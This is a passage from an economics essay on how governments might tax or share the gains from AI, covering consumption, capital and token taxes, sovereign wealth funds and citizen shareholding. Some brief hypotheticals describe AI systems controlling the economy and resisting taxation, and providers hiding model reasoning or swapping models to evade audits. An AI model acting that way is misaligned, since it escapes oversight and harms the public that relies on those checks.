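No government taxes ordinary wages at 77%, so the last column is more realistic. For comparison, all US taxes together come to about 25% of GDP. The 55% row roughly matches what capital's share would be in 2030 in Anthropic's extreme scenario. The formula overstates the long-run ceiling because it holds the capital stock fixed. Over time, fewer hours of work would also mean fewer machines.

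These figures are shares of output, though, and output may be growing very fast. If output rises tenfold while capital's share goes from 40% to 90%, the most a wage tax can raise still grows by about two-thirds in dollars. A wage tax could then still fund today's public services, but it couldn't give most people much of the gains from growth.

### Taxing spending instead

Korinek and Lockwood's main replacement is a tax on consumption. Suppose a government taxes all spending at 25% for ever. Somebody with 100 in the bank and 400 of future wages can now buy goods worth 400 instead of 500. A 20% tax on the wages and a one-time 20% levy on the bank balance would have the same effect. In general, a constant consumption tax at rate τ is equivalent to a tax on wages and a one-time levy on existing wealth, both at rate τ/(1 + τ). As wages shrink, the levy on existing wealth accounts for a growing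 share of the revenue.

A constant consumption tax also does not reduce the return on saving. Under the 25% tax, someone with 100 can buy goods worth 80 today, or save the money at 10% and buy goods worth 88 next year, so waiting still earns 10%. Under a 50% tax on the return, they could buy goods worth 100 today or 105 next year. This difference compounds, so over 30 years 100 saved at 10% grows to 1,745, but to only 432 if tax takes half the return every year.

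It matters a lot that the consumption tax rate is constant. If savers expect it to rise from 25% to 100%, a dollar they put aside will lose three-eighths of its buying power to the increase, so they will spend more now. A government that moves from wage taxes to consumption taxes in gradual, well-publicised steps would cause this. Korinek and Lockwood assume constant rates to keep the analysis simple, so they do not work out how to manage the move.

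Once wages disappear altogether, the tax can in theory bring everyone's consumption as close to equal as the government likes, while investors keep the full incentive to invest. If the government pays the revenue out equally, each person consumes a mixture of what they would have spent on their own and the national average. The mixture is half and half under a 100% tax and one-fifth to four-fifths under a 400% tax, and it keeps moving towards the national average as the rate rises.

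High tax rates push people into evasion, black markets and making things for themselves. Capable robots could make it much easier for people to avoid tax by making their own goods, since an owner whose machines build a house and grow the food buys very little. The waste a tax causes also rises with roughly the square of its rate, so tripling the rate makes the waste about nine times as large.

Economists usually advise taxing all goods at the same rate, mainly because of a theorem by Anthony Atkinson and Joseph Stiglitz, under which a government can redistribute more efficiently by taxing earnings than by taxing luxuries at higher rates. That argument no longer holds without earnings to tax, and Korinek and Lockwood expect governments to return to taxing different goods at different rates. For example, a uniform tax raises the price of a dishwasher but leaves washing up by hand untaxed. Governments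 could correct for this by setting higher rates on goods that people use in their untaxed time or in activities where evasion is common.

Matthew Weinzierl, an economist at Harvard Business School, thinks taxing consumption is closer to existing practice than it sounds. His *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood* (2025) points out that most rich countries already have a value-added tax (VAT), and that US income tax exempts so many kinds of saving that for most households it resembles a progressive consumption tax. If AI brings abundance, fairly low rates would be enough, and setting different rates for goods such as dishwashers and sponges would hardly be worth the trouble.

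That reassurance depends on people continuing to spend. Consumption is about two-thirds of US income, so replacing every US tax with a consumption tax would require a rate of about 37.5%. If owners reinvest so much that consumption falls to a third of output, raising the same share of output would require a rate of 75%. If consumption falls to a tenth of output, the rate would have to be 250%.

Consumption taxes fall hardest on the poor, who spend more of their income, but returning the revenue in equal payments more than makes up for this. At a rate of 37.5%, someone who spends $20,000 a year pays $7,500 in tax. If average spending is $60,000 and the government returns all the revenue equally, that person receives $22,500. Growiec and colleagues find that such a scheme narrows inequality, though by less than a tax aimed only at capital and AI, which few people own. However, their framework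 leaves out how saving responds to taxes, and the advantage of taxing consumption is that it protects saving.

### Taxing wealth that already exists

If a consumption tax works by reaching existing wealth, a government might as well tax that wealth directly. In theory, a one-time levy distorts behaviour less than any other tax, because people can't go back and accumulate less wealth. But they may save less afterwards if they expect another levy.

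The legal scholar Daniel Hemel (2024) explains in *Capital Taxation in the Middle of History* that standard theory puts the best capital tax at zero before anyone has made any saving choices and at 100% after everyone has made all of them. Every real government is somewhere between these points, with large fortunes already in place and future investors watching how those fortunes are taxed. A government gains by promising low taxes before investors build and then breaking the promise afterwards. Economists call this commitment problem time inconsistency. Investors can see the temptation in advance, so they don't believe the promise.

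A bill from US Senator Bernie Sanders would make the largest AI companies pay a single tax of half their stock, which a new sovereign wealth fund would then own (PYMNTS, *Senate Bill Would Require AI Firms to Yield Half Ownership to Public*, 2026). The government would then bear half the cost of each new data centre through lower dividends, so the tax itself need not discourage new investment.

Fear of a second levy could discourage investment. Investors who would normally build for a return of 8% a year would need almost 14% if they thought there was a one-in-ten chance each year of a levy taking half of what they own.

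Korinek and Lockwood set aside explicit wealth levies for this reason, and because many people regard them as expropriation. But a consumption tax has a similar problem. They acknowledge that an unexpected increase in it is an implicit levy on existing wealth, and a government that has surprised savers once can do it again. A promise not to raise a consumption tax again may still be more credible, because everybody pays the tax and voters notice when it rises.

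### Who pays a tax on capital

In Korinek and Lockwood's theory, a consumption tax is a better response to a rising capital share than a regular tax on income from capital. They prove that a government can replace any constant tax on the normal return with a higher consumption tax, adjust the wage tax and transfers, and leave nobody worse off. The proof requires that people can borrow freely and that their earning power doesn't change over time. People who cannot borrow or save would gain little from a higher return on saving but would still pay the higher consumption tax.

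When a government has raised consumption taxes as far as it can, taxing capital is the best option left. Some tax on capital is then always worthwhile if ownership is unequal, because revenue grows with the rate while waste grows with its square, so the first percentage point causes almost no waste. The best rate is higher the more capital belongs to people who have little need of extra money, and lower the more strongly saving responds to the tax.

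Trammell and Patel go much further and call a global progressive capital tax essentially the only way to stop inequality becoming extreme. Albrecht replies that workers would end up paying it. In the standard growth model, savers stop investing when their after-tax return falls below a certain level. A tax therefore reduces the number of machines until the rest earn enough to bring the after-tax return back to that level. Wages fall because each worker has fewer machines to work with. An agreement between all countries would stop owners from avoiding the tax by moving capital abroad, but they could still save less.

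How much workers lose depends on timing. The table below models a 20% tax on all capital income, with the proceeds given to workers. It assumes that savers require a fixed after-tax return and that the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is 1.

| Capital share before and after the tax | Workers' income at first | Wages alone in the long run | Workers' income in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
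| 40% | +13% | −14% | −2% |
| 70% | +47% | −41% | −13% |
| 90% | +180% | −87% | −62% |

So Albrecht is right within this model. Workers eventually lose from a capital tax even though they receive all the revenue, and they lose more as capital's share rises. But the harm comes from high rates. With capital's share at 70%, a 1% tax raises workers' income by 2.3% at first and lowers it by less than 0.1% in the long run, which is why Korinek and Lockwood can find some capital tax worthwhile.

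The effect of a tax on AI hardware also depends on whether owners can deduct the value the hardware loses as it ages. In Albrecht's example, the hardware ages fast and must earn 33% a year (30% for lost value and 3% for savers). A 20% tax on everything it earns would raise the required return to 41%. If owners can deduct the lost value first, the required return rises only to 33.75%, and wages barely move. But the tax then does little damage mostly because it collects little money. When capital's share is 70%, it would raise only about 1.6% of output, compared with 14% without the deduction.

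The main dispute is about why rich people save. Albrecht assumes that owners who earn too little will consume their wealth instead of reinvesting it. That seems reasonable for somebody saving for retirement, but a person with $200 billion would struggle to consume even a small part of it and may reinvest however low the return. If most capital belongs to people like that, they bear the tax. Owners also bear it if much of AI's profit is rent. And if wages do vanish, the tax can't reduce them further, so workers are better off with a transfer funded by a capital tax, even one that slows growth, than with no transfer at all.

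Trammell and Patel still overstate the case when they call a capital tax the "only way". Albrecht credits the economist Basil Halperin with the point that a government could also tax consumption or land. A government would find it hard to do without a capital tax only if capital owners spent so little that a consumption tax collected little from them.

Weinzierl defends capital taxes on quite different grounds. Most countries already tax dividends, interest, capital gains and company profits, despite decades of theory against it. Weinzierl argues that these taxes help people accept the political and economic system as legitimate, and that this benefit could easily outweigh the lost investment if AI makes a few owners enormously rich. Nobody has measured the benefit, so it can't be used to determine the right rate. But a model that leaves it out will probably set capital taxes too low.

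### Land, monopoly and luck

All sides of this argument can agree on taxing economic rent, because the tax doesn't reduce the activity that produces the rent. Land is the classic example. Korinek and Lockwood add radio spectrum, orbital slots for satellites, rare-earth deposits and datasets that nobody can recreate. The supply of some of these isn't completely fixed, since a heavy tax on known rare-earth deposits would discourage companies from looking for new ones.

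Taxes on land and natural resources will not raise much at first. Growiec and colleagues cite Trammell and Patel's observation that natural resources earn less than 5% of income, a share that has stayed fairly flat. At that share, even a perfect 100% tax would raise under a fifth of what US governments collect now. The share could rise a great deal once robots are plentiful and sites for them are scarce, but perhaps only after a long time. A tax on electricity is easy to collect because the meters already exist. But people have to build power stations, unlike land, so most of the price of electricity is not rent.

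Monopoly profits in AI could be much larger. In principle, a cash-flow tax takes a share of rent without lowering the normal rate of return. The government lets investors deduct the full cost of an investment at once, allows no deduction for interest, and taxes everything that comes back. Suppose the tax rate is 50%, the normal return is 8%, and an investor puts 100 into a project. The deduction saves 50 in tax, so the investor contributes only 50. If the project pays back 108 after a year, the investor keeps 54, which is still an 8% return. The government gave up 50 and collects 54, so it also earns only the normal return. If the project pays back 120, the government collects 60, and the additional 6 is half of the 12 in rent.

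After the event, a reward for risk looks the same as rent. Imagine ten AI companies that each invest 100. One will end up with 1,080 and the others with nothing, but nobody knows in advance which one will succeed. Investors as a group put in 1,000 and get back 1,080, a normal return of 8%. A legislator who looked only at the winner would think it had made a windfall of nearly 1,000. A 50% windfall tax on everything above a normal return would take 486 and leave the group with 594, and investors who expected this would not have invested.

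A cash-flow tax avoids the problem only if it treats losses like gains, which here means the government pays 450 to nine failed companies. Korinek and Lockwood note that this is hard to put into practice. Existing company taxes come close to exempting the normal return by letting companies deduct both depreciation and interest. If the law lets companies write off equipment faster than it loses value, these deductions can turn the tax on a debt-financed investment into a subsidy.

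A government that can't separate rent from the normal return has to tax both at one rate. Korinek and Lockwood find that the best such rate is higher than the best rate for ordinary capital, because part of the tax falls on rent, which doesn't shrink when taxed. The larger the share of AI profits that is rent, the higher the rate can be. The AI industry's possible tendency towards monopoly is therefore a good reason to tax its profits more heavily than theory recommends for the normal return, even if tax officials can't identify the rent exactly.

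### Competition changes what there is to tax

A government can tax monopoly profits only if they exist, and the model in Jackson and Kanik's *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (July 2026) shows how much this matters. In the model, people make AI. Machine-learning engineers and others who build AI become more valuable as it improves. Workers whom AI can replace, such as customer service staff and routine coders, have to compete with its falling price. Doctors, teachers and others who neither build AI nor can be replaced by it see their pay rise in line with GDP.

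If AI companies compete, they sell AI at cost, leaving no monopoly profit to tax. The money to compensate replaced workers must then come from the people who build AI, who gain more than the replaced workers lose. How the tax on them should change over time depends on what the government promises. The table applies Jackson and Kanik's formulas to two equal-sized groups of workers with the same starting wage, with AI productivity set at 1 when firms first adopt AI.

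| AI productivity | Tax on AI builders that keeps replaced workers' income at its old level | Tax that keeps the two groups' incomes equal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 25% | 37.5% |
| 16 | 19% | 47% |
| 100 | 9% | 49.5% |

A promise that nobody will lose eventually gets cheaper relative to the incomes that pay for it, because those incomes keep growing, but a promise to share the gains never does. Politicians who promise only that nobody will lose may therefore find it very easy to keep their word even while inequality rises enormously.

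A monopolist charges more for AI and sells less of it than competing firms would, so the pay of workers whom AI can replace falls by less, and part of the gain from AI becomes profit. Taxing that profit does not change the monopolist's decisions, because the same choices maximise profit before and after the tax. But the revenue comes late. Just after firms begin to use AI, replaced workers' losses grow in proportion to the improvement in AI, while monopoly profit grows with roughly the square of that improvement and so starts out very small. In Jackson and Kanik's simulation, a profit tax cannot fully compensate replaced workers until AI is about 5.9 times as productive as when firms began to use it, so the government needs another source of money until then.

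In this model, a price cap at the competitive level would do better than a partial profit tax, because it also undoes the monopolist's restriction of output. A 100% profit tax would also do better than a partial one, but only because Jackson and Kanik assume that a monopolist who can keep no profit will produce the competitive amount, whereas a real company might well stop trying.

The model also assumes that people work the same hours whatever the tax, so taxing engineers appears not to reduce output. And it assumes that people build AI, whereas in an intelligence explosion AI does most of that work. Jackson and Kanik say the same logic extends to other scarce inputs, including chips, energy, land and data. Governments would then need to tax the owners of those inputs, at a rate that again depends on how much of their income is rent. The result about timing probably still holds. Governments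 that plan to fund themselves from AI profits may find those profits too small when the first large groups of workers lose their jobs.

### When owners stop spending

A consumption tax raises nothing from someone who never consumes. In Korinek and Lockwood's second stage, either a few people who already have everything they want own the AI industry and reinvest nearly all its income, or AI systems themselves decide where the money goes. The general public then gets only what the government takes from the stock of capital. The government must decide how much to take each year, because capital it takes now can't grow and be taxed later.

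Let K be the capital stock at the start of a year, and suppose each unit of it grows to G units by the end of the year, after its owners' own spending. The government then takes a fraction τ of the stock for people to consume. This gives them τGK and leaves (1 − τ)GK to start the next year. If the initial stock is K₀, the stock after t years is K₀ · [(1 − τ)G]^t.

People value consumption by its logarithm, as in the welfare measure used earlier, and give next year's a weight of β relative to this year's. Adding up all future years, the part of their welfare that depends on the tax is

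ln τ / (1 − β) + β · ln(1 − τ) / (1 − β)²

The first term is the gain from taking a larger slice every year. The second is the loss from slower growth, which is heavy because it accumulates. Welfare is highest where a small increase in τ changes the two terms by equal and opposite amounts:

1/τ = β / ((1 − β)(1 − τ)), which gives τ = 1 − β

A common estimate of β is 0.96, so the best tax is about 4% a year. This tax does not depend on the growth rate. Faster growth makes waiting more rewarding, but it also makes people richer later, when they will need extra consumption less. With logarithmic utility, these two effects cancel exactly.

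The 4% tax applies to the entire capital stock, not just to profit. If capital grows 20% a year before tax, 100 becomes 120 and the government takes 4.8, which is 24% of the year's income. Company taxes at around that rate already exist, but they try to spare the normal return, while this one deliberately takes part of it.

The exact cancellation is a special case. Let η measure how willing people are to shift consumption between years, with 1 as the logarithmic case. The general formula is

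τ = 1 − β^η · G^(η − 1)

Korinek and Lockwood regard values of η below 1 as the most realistic. If η is 0.5, β is 0.96 and capital grows by 20% a year before tax, the best tax rate is about 11% of the stock, or 63% of the year's income. In the first year, people consume nearly 13 for every 100 of capital, compared with 4.8 when η is 1, but capital then grows by 7% a year instead of 15%. After about 14 years, the lower tax that is best when η is 1 brings in more each year. If growth before tax is 50% and η is still 0.5, the best rate rises to 20% of the stock.

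I would therefore treat 4% as one example and pay more attention to which way the rate moves. A society that expects very fast growth should probably take more now, because its descendants will be rich anyway. Impatience matters just as much. People who weighed their grandchildren's consumption almost equally with their own might set β at 0.99, for which the logarithmic formula gives 1%.

Other assumptions are harder to test. The model has one representative person with no other income, so it does not capture hunger during the first years of a low tax, when revenue is smallest. The owners' spending does not respond to the tax, because they also value their spending by its logarithm. That assumption also removes the commitment problem, since a government that reconsidered later would choose the same rate. The problem would return if owners moved or hid their capital.

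Weinzierl asks why AI systems that controlled the economy would let anyone tax them. If they did control it, the tax rate would hardly matter. While humans remain in charge, Weinzierl sees little difficulty, since the world would be rich enough to afford some lost investment. This is the relevant case for a non-catastrophic intelligence explosion. The remaining obstacle is political, because a few owners who reinvest nearly everything have the means and motive to oppose an annual tax on their capital.

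### Tokens, chips and robots

Legislators have mostly set the theory aside and proposed taxes on the visible parts of the AI industry. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists charges on data centres' electricity and water, chips, data, robotaxis and layoffs from automation, among others. *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (Roll Call, 2026) reports proposals in the US Congress, including taxes on tokens, the units of text that AI models process, and on the energy data centres use. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a House bill that would spend the revenue from a token tax on housing construction, infrastructure, child care and elder care.

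Korinek and Lockwood sort these ideas by whether they tax capital or consumption. A tax on owning chips or robots is a tax on capital. In the first stage it discourages people from building the machines that make everyone richer, so it is a fallback for when consumption taxes reach their limit. In the second stage it could become a main source of revenue. If chipmakers earn monopoly profits, a government can tax those in either stage. Some economists also favour temporary robot taxes because they slow automation or steer it towards tools that help workers.

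A tax on tokens is a consumption tax if it applies only when people buy AI services for themselves. If it also applies to businesses, it interferes with production. Suppose a firm can do a job with $10 of tokens or $10.50 of older software. A 10% token tax raises the cost of the tokens to $11, so the firm switches to the older software. The government collects nothing, and the job uses more resources than necessary. Korinek and Lockwood would therefore exempt business use, as a VAT does.

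Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, make the most detailed case for a token tax and accept this limit. They would add a percentage to the customer's bill, so a 10% tax on a dollar's worth of tokens would raise 10 cents. Because the customer's country would collect the tax, countries without AI companies would also receive revenue. They expect little harm to innovation, especially if small firms are exempt and the tax starts only once AI profits are very large.

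The exemption for business use weakens Irwin and colleagues' argument. They present the token tax as a kind of robot tax, meant to remove the tax advantage a company gets when it replaces a worker with a machine, but a company that replaces its accountants with AI is a business user and would pay nothing. A government could tax that company's tokens and accept the waste, or exempt them and leave the advantage in place. A general consumption tax would at least reach the value of the AI's work when customers buy the company's products.

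Enforcement is also less advanced than the proposal suggests. Irwin and colleagues want cloud companies, which run the models, to check token counts in up to three steps:

- An auditor first tries to verify the count from outside the model, using the cloud company's records.
- If that fails, the seller pays a standard amount based on average use of that kind of model.
- As a last resort, the seller has to let auditors examine how the model produced its output.

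They rate the token tax highly for auditability but call the first two steps unsolved problems, which leaves only the most intrusive step for now. A seller can split the same text into tokens in different ways, secretly substitute a cheaper model, or use reasoning hidden from outside auditors. Companies that run open models on their own chips send no bill, and Irwin and colleagues suggest tracking such chips through an international registry.

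The main alternative to a token tax is a tax on FLOPs, the elementary calculations that chips perform. Irwin and colleagues concede that a FLOP tax may be easier to audit but object that it measures the wrong thing. If a better program writes the same website with half the calculations, the tax halves, even though the website is worth just as much and takes the same number of tokens. But their own tax is a percentage of the price, so if competition makes providers pass the saving on to customers, the price halves and so does the token tax. Only a fixed charge per token would avoid this, and it would need constant revision because a newer model may use far fewer or far more tokens for the same job.

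Growiec and colleagues raise a deeper objection, that the base of a token tax will shrink. In their framework, software's share of income eventually falls. In the previous section's worked example, it falls from a peak of about 22% to 1%, so a 10% tax on that income would raise 2.2% of output at the peak and 0.1% later. The base of a tax on chips and robots would grow over the same period. At first, though, token taxes could reduce inequality more than capital taxes, because ownership of AI is even more concentrated than ownership of other capital.

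That result applies only to income from software, but the price of a token also has to cover chips, buildings and electricity. As software gets cheaper, those costs will make up more of the price. A token tax would then become mostly a tax on the final use of compute, and its revenue could last much longer than software's share of income.

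## Public wealth funds and shares owned by every citizen

A tax on capital leaves the machines with their existing owners but takes part of the income every year, which gives the owners a permanent reason to resist it. The public could instead own some of the machines. A sovereign wealth fund is a state-owned investment fund whose returns pay for public spending or for dividends to citizens. Under universal basic capital (UBC), the state gives every citizen income-earning assets, such as company shares, to own personally. Either way, people whose work is worth little would still have a claim on what the economy produces.

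### How the public acquires and uses shares

Norway and Alaska filled their funds with oil money. A government without such a windfall can buy shares with tax revenue or borrowed money, require companies to issue new shares to it, or accept shares in exchange for something companies need, such as a connection to the electricity grid. It can then keep the shares or pass them on to citizens. Growiec and colleagues describe a proposal that does both. Large companies would transfer part of their market value to a public fund, which would give everybody an equal number of "supershares". Each company's contribution could depend on its sales within the country, so a company would not save anything by moving abroad.

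| | Sovereign wealth fund | Universal basic capital |
|---|---|---|
| Legal owner | The state | Each citizen |
| Who votes | Fund managers or a public commission | Citizens, unless the shares carry no votes |
| Payouts | Public services or equal cash dividends | Dividends straight to each citizen |
| Resale | The fund's rules decide | The law usually has to limit or ban it |

Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, put the main proposals in order of how much control they give citizens over capital, starting with the least:

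- With philanthropy, the owners of the robots give money away because they expect it of each other, and everyone else has no control at all.
- A universal basic income (UBI), a regular cash payment to everyone, leaves citizens with only their votes in elections. Their government can tax and regulate companies that do business in the country.
- A sovereign wealth fund makes the state a shareholder too. It can vote on company decisions and collect dividends even if the company moves abroad.
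- UBC lets citizens vote and collect dividends themselves, without going through the state.
- UBC with kill switches gives each citizen legal ownership of some valuable equipment and a device that can direct it, shut it down or even destroy it.

The last arrangement is meant to replace strikes. Workers can stop production by staying at home, which may be part of why democracy and welfare states spread after industrialisation. If robots did all the work, citizens could stop some of that work only by switching off robots. Trammell and Ho offer the idea mainly to show how far the principle could go, and they warn that building destruction mechanisms into important infrastructure could be immensely dangerous.

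Kill switches would also quickly become less effective in a fast-growing economy. If citizens destroyed a tenth of all machines and the stock then grew by 30% a year, it would return to its old size in about five months. Citizens would need switches on a large share of new machines as well as old ones.

The ordering is approximate, since a democratic fund that votes its shares aggressively might give citizens more influence than millions of small shareholders who rarely vote.

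A government could also pay people cash and let them buy shares if they want. Trammell and Ho give three reasons why it might not. People may save too little or invest badly, partly because they are used to living on wages. Widespread ownership may protect everybody from domination by a few owners, a benefit that no single buyer takes into account. And a large fund can invest in private companies that are closed to small savers. These reasons are similar to those for giving people food stamps instead of cash, and may not convince people who dislike food stamps.

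### Ownership as insurance

Nobody knows whether AI will replace most human work, but a stake in AI can insure people against that possibility. For example, suppose a worker with a stake earns a wage of 100. If AI doesn't replace most work, the wage stays at 100 and the stake pays 2. If it does, the wage falls to 40 and the stake pays 60. The table compares the stake with a fixed cash payment that costs the same on average, assuming a one-in-ten chance that AI replaces most work.

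| Worker's income | AI disappoints | AI replaces most work | Equally good certain income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wage alone | 100 | 40 | 91 |
| Wage plus a fixed payment of 7.8 | 107.8 | 47.8 | 99 |
| Wage plus the stake | 102 | 100 | 102 |

The last column uses the logarithmic measure of welfare. The stake does better than the fixed payment because it pays little when the worker is doing well and a lot when the wage collapses. A cash payment that rose with profits would work as well if future governments kept paying it.

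The stake is also much cheaper before anyone knows how AI will turn out. If investors agree that AI has a one in ten chance of replacing most work, the stake should cost about 7.8 today, leaving aside interest and any reward for risk. After that happens, a government would have to pay 60 for the same stake or raise 60 in tax.

This comparison makes buying early look better than it is, because nine times out of ten the government will have paid 7.8 for something worth 2. The average cost is the same either way. Buying early helps by reducing the waste that taxes cause, which rises with roughly the square of the amount raised. Raising 7.8 for certain causes waste proportional to 7.8², or about 61. Waiting carries a one-in-ten chance of having to raise 60, with waste of 3,600, and a nine-in-ten chance of raising 2, with waste of 4. The average is about 364, six times as much. A boom would also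 enlarge the tax base, but the base would have to grow more than sixfold before waiting became less wasteful.

Buying early also avoids the commitment problem of a levy on existing wealth. Investors have little reason to fear government share purchases at the market price, because the sellers are paid. Growiec and colleagues credit the insurance argument to Korinek and Lockwood, who think that broad ownership of AI companies could avoid the need for highly distorting capital taxes.

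AI shares may even be a bargain for workers. The people who own most of them will already be rich if AI succeeds, so an extra payout in that case is worth relatively little to them. They will want a high average return, which keeps the share price down. Workers would value the payout far more, but many have no savings to buy shares.

### Changing who owns capital

Among the policies Growiec and colleagues survey, universal basic capital (UBC) is the only one that directly changes who owns capital. Suppose one person in a group of ten owns all the capital, which earns 100 a year. A 50% tax paid out equally gives each person 5 a year, and so does dividing half the shares equally among the ten. But under the tax, one person still owns all the capital and gains whenever they avoid the tax, while the share transfer leaves the other nine each owning 5% of the capital.

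The difference matters more as wages shrink. UBC payouts also rise automatically with profits, while a legislature has to keep raising a UBI to match, and capital owners would gain by lobbying legislators to delay increases.

The word "only" depends partly on the model's assumption that inequality of ownership otherwise stays constant. Over time, a capital tax would slow the growth of large fortunes, and some people would use their cash payments to buy shares.

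A single transfer of shares also will not keep ownership broad forever. Suppose a citizens' fund and private investors each own half of all capital, which earns 20% a year. The fund pays out 5% of its value annually, while the private investors reinvest 90% of their income. The fund grows by 15% a year and private wealth by 18%. After 20 years, the fund's share has fallen from 50% to about 37%. To stay at 50%, the fund would have to pay out less or keep receiving new shares.

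If people can sell their shares, ownership can become concentrated again much faster. Somebody who can't pay the rent might sell a share that pays 5 a year for 50. If payouts grew by 20% a year, keeping the share would have brought in a total of 130 over the next ten years, and the person would still own it. Buyers will mostly be people with money to spare, so the shares end up with the same sort of people who owned them before. Growiec and colleagues conclude that people should not be able to transfer or accumulate UBC holdings, because the effect on inequality would otherwise collapse.

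A ban on sales also has to cover borrowing, since somebody who pledges all future payouts to a lender has effectively sold the share. US law already stops people from borrowing against their Social Security payments. But the ban hurts anybody who urgently needs a large sum, such as for an operation, and prevents shareholders from leaving a badly run company. In 1994 the economist John Roemer proposed a partial solution in which citizens would receive coupons that they could move between mutual funds but could not exchange for cash.

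### Norway, Alaska and Russia

Norway set up its fund in 1990 to invest its oil revenue. According to *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (Zuckerman, 2026), the fund now manages well over $2 trillion, or more than $390,000 for each citizen, and owns over 2% of all European shares. The government aims to spend no more than about 3% of the fund's value in an average year, or nearly $12,000 per person at its current value. The money funds public services instead of direct payments to citizens.

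Two rules limit political interference in Norway's fund. It invests only abroad, so politicians cannot use it to rescue a Norwegian company, and it cannot hold more than 10% of the voting shares in any one company. Norway also had a surplus to save and a small population to share it. A US fund worth as much per person would hold about $130 trillion, roughly four times US GDP.

Alaska's fund also began with oil revenue, but it has paid every eligible resident a cash dividend since 1982. Bernie Sanders's US Senate bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, lists payments of $3,284 in 2022, $1,312 in 2023, $1,702 in 2024 and $1,000 in 2025. The dividend has clearly been unstable, although the 2022 figure included a one-time energy payment. The 2025 payment equalled the first one in 1982, when a dollar bought more than three times as much.

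The instability comes mostly from politics. Alaska's constitution protects the fund's principal but not the dividend. In 1999, about 83% of voters opposed using some of the fund's earnings to pay for government. Oil prices fell sharply in 2014, causing a large deficit in a state with no income tax, and in 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half the money for that year's dividend. The state supreme court ruled in 2017 that the legislature had to approve the dividend each year like any other spending. Since then, legislators have divided the fund's earnings between the dividend, schools and other services, and have usually paid a smaller dividend than the formula still in state law calls for.

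Alaskans receive a popular dividend from the state's fund, but they don't own shares in it. This keeps them from selling or squandering a share, but it also means they can't stop the legislature from spending the fund's earnings on something else. Supporters of universal basic capital (UBC) can reasonably argue that a government would find it harder to take shares from named owners.

From October 1992, Russia's government distributed about 148 million vouchers, roughly one for each citizen, with a face value of 10,000 roubles. People could exchange them for shares in state companies, place them in investment funds or sell them for cash. Inflation had destroyed most household savings, and many people sold immediately. The price was at times below $10, and at $10 each, all the vouchers together would have cost about $1.5 billion.

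By mid-1994, the government had privatised about 15,000 medium and large companies, but ownership was far from equal, and the resale of vouchers was only one cause. Managers and workers could buy shares in their own companies on favourable terms and gained a majority in most of them, while many of the funds that collected other people's vouchers failed. In 1995, under a separate scheme, bankers obtained stakes in some of the most valuable oil and metal companies by lending the government money and taking shares as security. A ban on selling vouchers would have helped people keep their stakes, but it would not have protected them from dishonest fund managers or from insiders who took the best assets first.

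### The proposals of 2026

Sanders's bill covers companies that earn more than $200 million a year from AI data centres, AI chips and other computing equipment, large AI models or advanced robots. A covered company with 100 shares would have to issue 100 new ones to the fund. The existing owners would keep their shares, but their stake in the company would halve. A company with other businesses would have 90 days to separate them from its AI business.

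A seven-member commission, appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would vote the fund's shares and choose as many directors of each company as its stake allowed. No more than four commissioners could be affiliated with the same party, and the president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect or misconduct. Each year Congress could spend 5% of the fund's average value, less running costs, on cash payments and on needs such as health care and housing. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* (Office of Senator Bernie Sanders) estimates that this would initially provide just over $1,000 per person.

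Sanders introduced the bill on 18 June 2026 as its only sponsor. BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) lists no action after its referral to the Senate Finance Committee the same day. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) describes the bill as unlikely to become law under a Republican Congress. It will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027 and would then have to be reintroduced.

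The bill could also fail in court. IANS's *US bill seeks 50 pc stake in AI companies* (2026) reports a Congressional Research Service warning that companies or shareholders could challenge the compulsory transfer as unconstitutional. The US constitution requires compensation when the government takes private property, so a court might have to decide whether a tax payable in shares counts as a taking. Full compensation would cost about $7 trillion, roughly what the federal government spends in a year.

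President Donald Trump has shown interest in a smaller public stake. In 2025 he ordered officials to draft plans for a sovereign wealth fund, and his government has since acquired stakes in Intel, US Steel and other companies. Zuckerman notes that economists on both the left and right object to a US fund because the government runs a deficit and would have to borrow the money. In June 2026 Trump said he would discuss public ownership with AI companies, but Stan (2026) reported in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* that no legal mechanism for it existed.

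By October, Trump had still not committed to taking shares in the leading AI companies. He said he would not nationalise them, but when asked about taking shares, he answered, "I might. Maybe I could do that" (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*). Anthropic and the administration have denied discussing a stake in that company.

Earlier in 2026, OpenAI proposed a "public wealth fund" that would give every citizen a stake in growth from AI, including people with no investments. In July, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026) relayed a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had suggested that leading AI companies each give 5% of their shares. *Silicon Valley Socialism* (Cameron, 2026) cites a later report that Altman had privately rejected such a plan, so OpenAI's position is unclear.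 At OpenAI's valuation of $850 billion, 5% of the company would be worth about $125 per American, and paying out 5% of that each year would give each person about $6. If every company in Sanders's $7 trillion estimate gave 5%, the annual payout would still be only about $100 per person.

In *A Piece of the Machine*, the British MP Liam Byrne (2026) proposes expanding Britain's existing Sovereign AI Fund into a National AI Dividend Fund. When public money, infrastructure, data or other scarce assets help AI companies make a profit, the fund would take a share of the gains in return. Electricity is the obvious example of a scarce asset. Britain has at least 500 data centres, another 315 projects have applied to join the grid, and some companies have been offered connection dates as late as 2033.

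A company might willingly give the state some of its shares to get a grid connection several years early. The state would in effect collect part of the economic rent from a scarce connection, which need not discourage building as long as the shares are worth less than the time saved. But a data centre's owner may earn only a small part of the profit from the AI that runs there. If the rest goes to a model company in California, a British fund with shares in the data centre will receive none of it.

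Byrne also hopes a dividend would make people more willing to use AI. He cites a poll in which only 7% of the British public thought AI's benefits would be shared fairly. The fund is so far his own suggestion, not government policy.

### Valuing the shares and finding the cash

Sanders's estimate of $7 trillion assumes that the companies keep their current value after the government takes half of each. Cameron doubts this, because Sanders openly wants the public to be able to slow the companies down. If the new owners' plans reduced the companies' value by 30%, the fund would start with $4.9 trillion and could pay about $720 per person.

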